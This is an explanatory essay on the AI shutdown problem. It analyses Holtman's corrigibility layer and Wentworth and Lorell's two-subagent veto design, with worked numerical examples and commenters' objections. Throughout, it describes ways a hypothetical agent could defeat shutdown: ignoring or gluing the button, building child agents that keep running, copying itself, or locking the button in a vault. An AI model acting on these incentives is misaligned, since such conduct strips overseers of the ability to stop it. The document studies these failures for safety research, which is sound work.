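The 14.7 is the sum of 9.4 for six petrol cars and 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.3 for everything after the button press. Wentworth is therefore right that, with f_c alone, the agent prefers the machine that ignores the button. The version with nine tenths of f_c would prefer it too, by 17.9 to 14.7.

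He was less confident that the preference would survive g_c, and with the threshold at 5 it doesn't. The machine that ignores the button always scores −20 on the shutdown goal, so the agent incurs the penalty in every step and ends up at about −99,980. The other machine scores −20 + 30 × 0.9ⁿ when n petrol cars are still to come before the press. That is −4.1 at the start, 4.3 with two cars to come and 7 with one. The score is below 5 only in the first five steps, so the agent incurs the penalty only in those steps and ends up at about −40,936, which is much better.

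This creates a new problem, because the penalty on the button-reading machine stops only when the press is near. If the agent had a single chance, at the start, to bring the press forward from six steps to five, taking it would save about 6,560 points. The agent would take it even if that meant giving up many cars, which breaks requirement 3. So the 2023 reader's conclusion is correct, although for a different reason. Holtman writes that the contribution of g_c doesn't depend on the moment of the press. That is true of his second assembly line, which an agent with the shutdown goal could stop at any time by sending a signal, but not of a machine that waits for the button.

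A threshold of −10 would remove the problem here, since only the machine that ignores the button scores below it. But if the button press were more than ten steps away, the button-reading machine would also start below −10. With a threshold below −20, g_c would never apply to either machine, and the agent would again prefer the one that ignores the button.

The size of the rest of the factory also matters. Suppose the agent also runs the usual ten-car line, which it can switch to electric cars at any time. An agent with the shutdown goal would earn 100 from that line and lose 20 on the unstoppable machine. The remaining 80 is well above 5, so there is no penalty, and the agent chooses the machine that ignores the button. g_c guarantees only a minimum level of success after shutdown, and a large enough factory can meet that minimum with some unstoppable machines still running.

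Wentworth also complained that the paper fixes each new failure with another patch, and that such patches tend to fail in conditions nobody has considered. The reader who defended Holtman agreed that the fixed penalties were unsatisfying. The bribes and the test case both support this criticism, since in each the result depends on how a number chosen in advance compares with the size of something in the world.

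### What Holtman proved and what he argued

Holtman concludes that the agent with f_c and g_c meets all six requirements if C1 to C3 hold, the world isn't hostile, and the designers take some physical precautions. The support for this conclusion is much stronger for some requirements than for others.

| Requirement | Support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shuts down after a press | Proved, and simulated | Needs C1 to C3, or only a version of C1 with the Appendix B correction |
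| 2. No incentive to prevent a press | Simulated for lobbying; otherwise argued and left to physical design | Tampering must cost the agent something |
| 3. No incentive to cause a press | Simulated for lobbying; otherwise argued and left to physical design | Free tampering; g_c when a machine reads the button |
| 4. Successors keep the shutdown goal | Incentive proved, and simulated | A large enough bribe outweighs it |
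| 4. Child agents obey shutdown | Simulated for a second car line; argued for child agents with sub-goals | Engines, and unstoppable machines too small to trigger g_c |
| 5. Otherwise pursues the normal goal | Proved, and simulated | The proof is for R'_N, which includes g_c, rather than R_N |
| 6. Keeps what shutdown needs | Simulated in one case, and argued | Guarantees only the minimum that the designers choose |

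The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than this, describing a safety layer that adds corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, said before reading Holtman's that he would be very surprised if it fulfilled such large claims, and warned others not to take them at face value.

Alex Turner, who studies why AI systems might seek power, raised a more specific objection after reading about six pages. He thought Holtman had proved a formal property of an agent in a known environment and then called it corrigibility, which he saw as something much broader. To Turner, corrigibility suggests an agent that recognises its motives may be flawed and defers to people for that reason, and he didn't know how anyone would begin to define this mathematically.

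Holtman answered that he used "corrigible" to mean the six listed properties, five of which come from the 2015 paper, and that the abstract limits the result to "a large set of non-hostile universes". He did not guarantee zero risk. When Turner suggested that the layer might only make it significantly more likely that an agent won't resist correction, Holtman said that was what he had meant. This claim is much weaker than the one the abstract appears to make, and it fits the table better.

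They also disagreed about the button. Holtman said that existing AI systems read simple on-off signals reliably. Turner replied that the agent would also have to distinguish people pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman's proofs don't address this problem, because the paper assumes that the agent's sensors measure what they are supposed to.

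## Wentworth and Lorell's agent with two subagents and a veto

John Wentworth and David Lorell give their agent both goals from the start, whereas Holtman's agent pursues one at a time, with a correction term to offset the switch. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* again assumes two utility functions, u1 for the normal goal and u2 for shutdown. It keeps the two-step setting of the 2015 paper, in which any press of the shutdown button comes between the agent's first and second actions. One action can be a large bundle of smaller ones, such as building several child agents.

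Wentworth and Lorell want an agent that responds to the shutdown button, doesn't manipulate it, and builds only child agents that do the same, including any agents those children build. They don't claim to solve the whole shutdown problem.

### The design

The agent contains two subagents, each an expected utility maximiser:

- Subagent 1 maximises E[u1 | do(button = unpressed), observations].
- Subagent 2 maximises E[u2 | do(button = pressed), observations].

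Because do() sets the button from outside, subagent 1 plans as if the button will stay up, and subagent 2 as if it will go down, whatever anyone does. At each step the two must agree on an action. If either vetoes, the agent takes a default action.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents can negotiate and sign binding contracts, that both are ideal reasoners, and that the default action isn't the best outcome for either of them. In a deliberately informal essay, they argue for three claims but don't prove any of them.

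### Betting everything on the button

The first claim is that the subagents will bet all their influence on whether the button is pressed. Subagent 1 agrees to let subagent 2 choose the second action if the button is pressed, and subagent 2 agrees to let subagent 1 choose it if the button is not pressed. Each gives up control only in a case it treats as impossible, so each sees the deal as pure gain. The agent then acts entirely on u2 if the button is pressed and entirely on u1 otherwise.

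This bet matters because vetoes alone would not keep the agent away from the button. In *Why Not Subagents?*, an earlier essay by Wentworth and Lorell, John and David share a pizza and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Anchovy is David's favourite and John's least favourite, so John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. Both can do better with a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the only overall change is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that subagents with vetoes will keep making such contracts until together they act as a single utility maximiser.

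*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* applies this to the shutdown button. Let mushroom be a worse outcome without a press, pepperoni a better outcome without a press, and anchovy an outcome with a press. Under the contract, the agent now causes a press in some cases and prevents one in others. The overall chance of a press stays the same, but people no longer control when it happens.

The pizza argument assumes that John and David have the same beliefs. The two subagents plan on opposite assumptions about the button, and neither can consider a plan that changes whether the button is pressed. Each subagent also expects to lose nothing by betting on the button, so Wentworth reasons as if they make that bet first. Any later contract must then be acceptable to both of them given that bet.

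A commenter asked how a subagent can keep working once it observes something that contradicts its assumption. For example, after someone presses the button, subagent 1 sees that it is pressed but still plans as if nobody had pressed it. Wentworth replied that do() is partly a feature of the planning machinery, and that all agents that reason causally have this oddity. He admitted that he hadn't fully worked out how this answer applies to this design.

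### Comparing each action with the default

The second claim is that the agent's first action must be at least as good as the default on both goals, because otherwise one subagent would veto it. This requirement is meant to fix the 2015 agent's tendency to build machines that don't stop. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| First action | u1, with do(button = unpressed) | u2, with do(button = pressed) | Result |
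|---|---|---|---|
| Default: build nothing | 10 | 10 | Happens if either vetoes |
| Build a child agent that ignores the button | 31 | −50 | Subagent 2 vetoes |
| Build a child agent that obeys the button | 30 | 12 | Both accept |

The 2015 agent would build the child agent that ignores the button, to gain one extra point on the normal goal. In Wentworth and Lorell's agent, Subagent 2 vetoes this because it plans for the button to be pressed, and that child agent would keep working after the press. Subagent 1 still prefers the 30 points from the child agent that obeys the button to the default's 10, so the agent builds the one that obeys.

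The veto guarantees only that the agent does no worse than the default. If the default scored −60 on u2, both child agents would score higher. Wentworth and Lorell also accept that the agent could build a child agent that maximises only u1, provided this did no harm on u2.

Whether the agent does harm depends on how the designers write u2. Suppose u1 counts paperclips and u2 rewards only the suspension of the original agent. Both subagents would gain from building a child agent that immediately suspends the original and then fills the world with paperclips. Holtman's shutdown goal had the same problem, since it didn't count petrol engines.

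### Whether the agent leaves the button alone

The third claim is that the agent won't try to manipulate the button, because both subagents act as if nothing in the world affects it. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident about this claim. They worry that bets with outsiders who don't reason with do() might give the agent a reason to manipulate the button.

One commenter thought the claim was false and tested it with three equally likely scenarios. In A the button is pressed, and in B it isn't. Both scenarios are worth 0 on both goals. In C, the AI gains control of the button, and the subagents must agree in advance whether the AI will press it. C has u1 = 6 and u2 = −6. The do() figures here are newly calculated, on the assumption that setting the button doesn't change what each scenario is worth.

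| Expected value | Plan to press in C | Plan not to press in C |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1, conditioning on no press | 0 | 3 |
| Subagent 2, conditioning on a press | −3 | 0 |
| Subagent 1, with do(button = unpressed) | 2 | 2 |
| Subagent 2, with do(button = pressed) | −2 | −2 |

With conditioning, both subagents prefer the plan not to press. Subagent 1 wants scenario C, which is good for it, to count among the cases without a press. Subagent 2 wants C, which is bad for it, kept out of the cases with a press. They would therefore agree to manipulate the button. With do(), each subagent averages over all three scenarios whatever the plan, so neither gains from manipulation. Wentworth pointed out that the critic had used conditioning. The critic agreed and found no flaw in the do() version on this point.

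This makes the agent indifferent to the button, which is weaker than making it protect the button. Wentworth confirmed to another commenter that subagent 2 wouldn't veto the button's removal. The hope is that subagent 1 won't bother to remove it. If somebody offered the agent one paperclip to glue the button in place, subagent 1 would gain a paperclip and subagent 2 would lose nothing, so the agent would accept. Like Holtman's proposal, this one relies on tampering having some downside for the agent.

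Wentworth also expects the design to have the usual failures of causal reasoning, such as those that arise when someone simulates an agent to predict its choices. He suggested the subagents could apply do() to every simulated copy of the button as well as the real one.

### Bets at bad odds

Jessica Taylor objected, as she had to the earlier do() design, that the agent will bet that the button's state has nothing to do with whether people try to press it. Suppose people try to press it half the time and the button always works. An outsider offers the agent a bet in which it wins 3 points if the button's state fails to match what people tried to do and loses 2 points if it matches.

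Subagent 1 assumes the button stays up, so it expects a mismatch whenever people try to press it, which is half the time. It values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. Subagent 2 assumes the button goes down, so it expects a mismatch whenever people don't try to press it, and also values the bet at 0.5. Neither vetoes the bet, because each wrongly expects a mismatch half the time, and the agent loses 2 points every time.

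Wentworth replied that some inefficiency might be acceptable in a corrigible agent, though he would rather avoid it. His first idea was to add a third subagent that has no interest in the agent's actions and only tries to profit from the agent's internal bets, using an accurate model of the world. This would correct the agent's odds. But a subagent that knows what affects the button might again give the agent a reason to influence it, and Wentworth had no good argument either way.

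Another commenter thought the design therefore fails the original problem, which asked for an agent that doesn't lose capability by acting on false beliefs. Thornley added that it might be hard to keep the subagents mistaken about shutdown, and that the mistake could distort their other beliefs. Wentworth agreed that this was a drawback.

### A button that nobody can reach

The critic with the three scenarios also worried that the agent might lock the button in a vault full of sensors, with no people inside. Both subagents have staked everything on the button's state, so both badly want to know what it is. People could prevent that by cutting the button's wires or standing between it and the agent's camera. Neither subagent would object to the vault, because neither thinks people affect whether the button goes down.

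Wentworth also used this motive to answer a commenter who had argued that the agent would copy itself to other machines and leave out the part that transmits the button's signal. He replied that each subagent expects the button to end up in the state that favours it, so each loses if the button is misread. The agent would therefore interfere with the signal only to make it more accurate, and its copies would respect the signal too. This is a good reason to expect the agent to protect the part that transmits the signal, but it also supports the argument about the vault, which neither Wentworth nor Lorell answered.

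Wentworth and Lorell concede that their agent does not aim to keep the button working or the operators alive, and that it would not particularly avoid an action that killed the operators as a side effect.

Carey and Everitt give a way to describe what is missing. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if people request shutdown, the agent and everything it has built shut down.
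- Vigilance: people request shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to do worse by letting the agent continue.
- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves people no worse off, on average, than a neutral level.

Carey and Everitt prove that any agent meeting all three conditions leaves people no worse off on average than that neutral level. Wentworth and Lorell's design aims for obedience. Whether the agent is cautious depends on how the designers choose u2 and the default action. The design does not support vigilance, because neither subagent has a reason to tell people what they would need to know before deciding whether to press the button. Carey and Everitt find the same gap in Taylor's earlier method, which they call causal indifference, and Everitt noted that this method is closely related to Wentworth and Lorell's design.

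### Choosing the default action

Wentworth and Lorell consider the choice of default action the most important new problem their design creates. Doing nothing is the obvious default, but if it is also the best outcome for u2, subagent 2 will veto everything else and the agent will never act. Doing nothing may also be unsafe, for example if the agent is already operating heavy machinery. One commenter thought that finding a good default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

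Another suggested keeping "do nothing" as the default and adding an action that does nothing except give subagent 2 an extra point, so that the subagents would have something to trade. If a useful action lowered subagent 2's score by one point, subagent 2 could accept a coin toss between that action and the new one, since on average it would be no worse off than under the default. The agent would then be idle half the time.

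Thornley gave an example in which the veto blocks a sensible investment. Before any shutdown, the default yields 0 at every step, while investing yields −1 at the first step and 10 at every later step. Subagent 2 is sure that shutdown comes at the second step, so it expects −1 before shutdown from investing and 0 from the default, and vetoes the investment.

Wentworth answered that these figures measure the normal goal, and that an investment that lowers u1 by a point might not lower u2 at all. This answer works if u2 doesn't depend on whatever the investment uses up. If u2 is higher when the agent shuts down with money unspent or equipment intact, Thornley's objection stands unless subagent 1 can offer something in return.

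### Dividing the bargaining power

If many first actions beat the default on both goals, the subagents have to settle on one. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to subagent 1, so that the agent mainly pursues the normal goal while keeping the option of shutdown. A commenter objected that a veto is already a form of power, because subagent 2 could demand half of the benefits and threaten to veto everything until it got them. Each subagent might also rush to commit to its threats first.

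The same commenter considered three remedies. The designers could set each subagent's bargaining power by how much computing power they give it, but this gives up the assumption of ideal reasoners. They could make some vetoes work only part of the time, but this weakens the protection against unstoppable child agents and leaves the threats in place. Or they could give the subagents beliefs about each other that make threats look unwise, but those beliefs might be false and might affect how the agent treats other agents in the world. Neither Wentworth nor Lorell answered in the discussion.

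Wentworth and Lorell also did not answer a comment that the subagents would have a reason to destroy each other before the button press to remove the veto. The bet on the button weakens this motive, because each subagent already expects to control the second action. But the veto still restricts the first action, so a subagent would gain by disabling the other if it could. Wentworth and Lorell list this among the problems they assume away, along with the risk that a subagent escapes the negotiation and acts in the world on its own.

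If negotiation does work, Wentworth expects the two subagents to combine into something like a single utility maximiser. The probability this agent assigns to a button press would mostly reflect the subagents' relative bargaining power rather than the evidence. This makes the result very similar to Taylor's formula, with subagent 1's bargaining power in place of q, the weight of the normal goal.

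The veto can rule out the child agent that scores highest under Taylor's formula. With q = 0.99 and the figures in the table of child agents, the formula gives 0.99 × 31 − 0.01 × 50 = 30.19 for the child agent that ignores the button and 29.82 for the one that obeys. The first scores higher, but subagent 2 would veto it. If the default scored −60 on u2, below that child agent's −50, the veto would no longer rule out the child agent that ignores the button, and an agent with this division of power would build it.

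A commenter asked whether the subagents were needed. A single agent could calculate both expected utilities and consider only actions that beat the default on each. This would remove the threats and the fighting, and would reject the same child agent in the table. The designers would still need a default and a rule for choosing among the remaining actions. They would also have to program the switch from u1 to u2 after the button is pressed, which the two subagents are supposed to arrange through their bet.

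### More than one chance to press

The two-step setting allows only one press. For an agent that runs longer, Wentworth and Lorell propose one subagent for each time T at which the first press could come, and one more for the case in which it never comes:

- Subagent T maximises E[u2 | do(button unpressed before T, button pressed at T), observations].
- Subagent ∞ maximises E[u1 | do(button unpressed at every time), observations].

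A commenter described how the original pair could fail in a longer run. Subagent 1 proposes a child agent that checks the button only in the first round and then permanently pursues whichever goal that check selects. Subagent 2 agrees because it is certain the button will be pressed in that round. If the button isn't pressed, the child agent pursues u1, no longer needs the button, and eventually destroys it. Another commenter replied that the original model has only one round. In the extended version, the subagents that expect later presses would have a reason to veto this child agent if ignoring those presses made it do worse than the default by their goal, but not otherwise.

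Wentworth and Lorell hope to use the same structure for instructions other than shutdown, with one subagent for each possible sequence of instructions. The number of subagents with a veto then grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no instructions can form 1,024 sequences. If each of those subagents independently had a 1% chance of vetoing an action, the chance that none would is about 1 in 29,000. The commenter who raised this problem thought the design might still work for shutdown alone, where each extra time step adds only one subagent. Another commenter pointed out that subagents expecting presses at nearly the same time would have nearly the same preferences.

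### Work since 2024

Wentworth credits Thornley with making him think about subagents as a tool for corrigibility, but Thornley's own work has taken a different direction. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so that they prefer neither an early shutdown nor a late one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Like the two subagents, this agent disregards the actual chance of shutdown, but it needs no veto, default action or negotiation.

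Researchers have also begun to test this approach in small simulations. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes simple agents trained in grid worlds that contain coins and a button that delays shutdown. The experiment measures how well the agents pursue their goal within each possible run length, and how randomly they choose between the lengths. Nobody appears to have built or simulated Wentworth and Lorell's agent in a comparable way.
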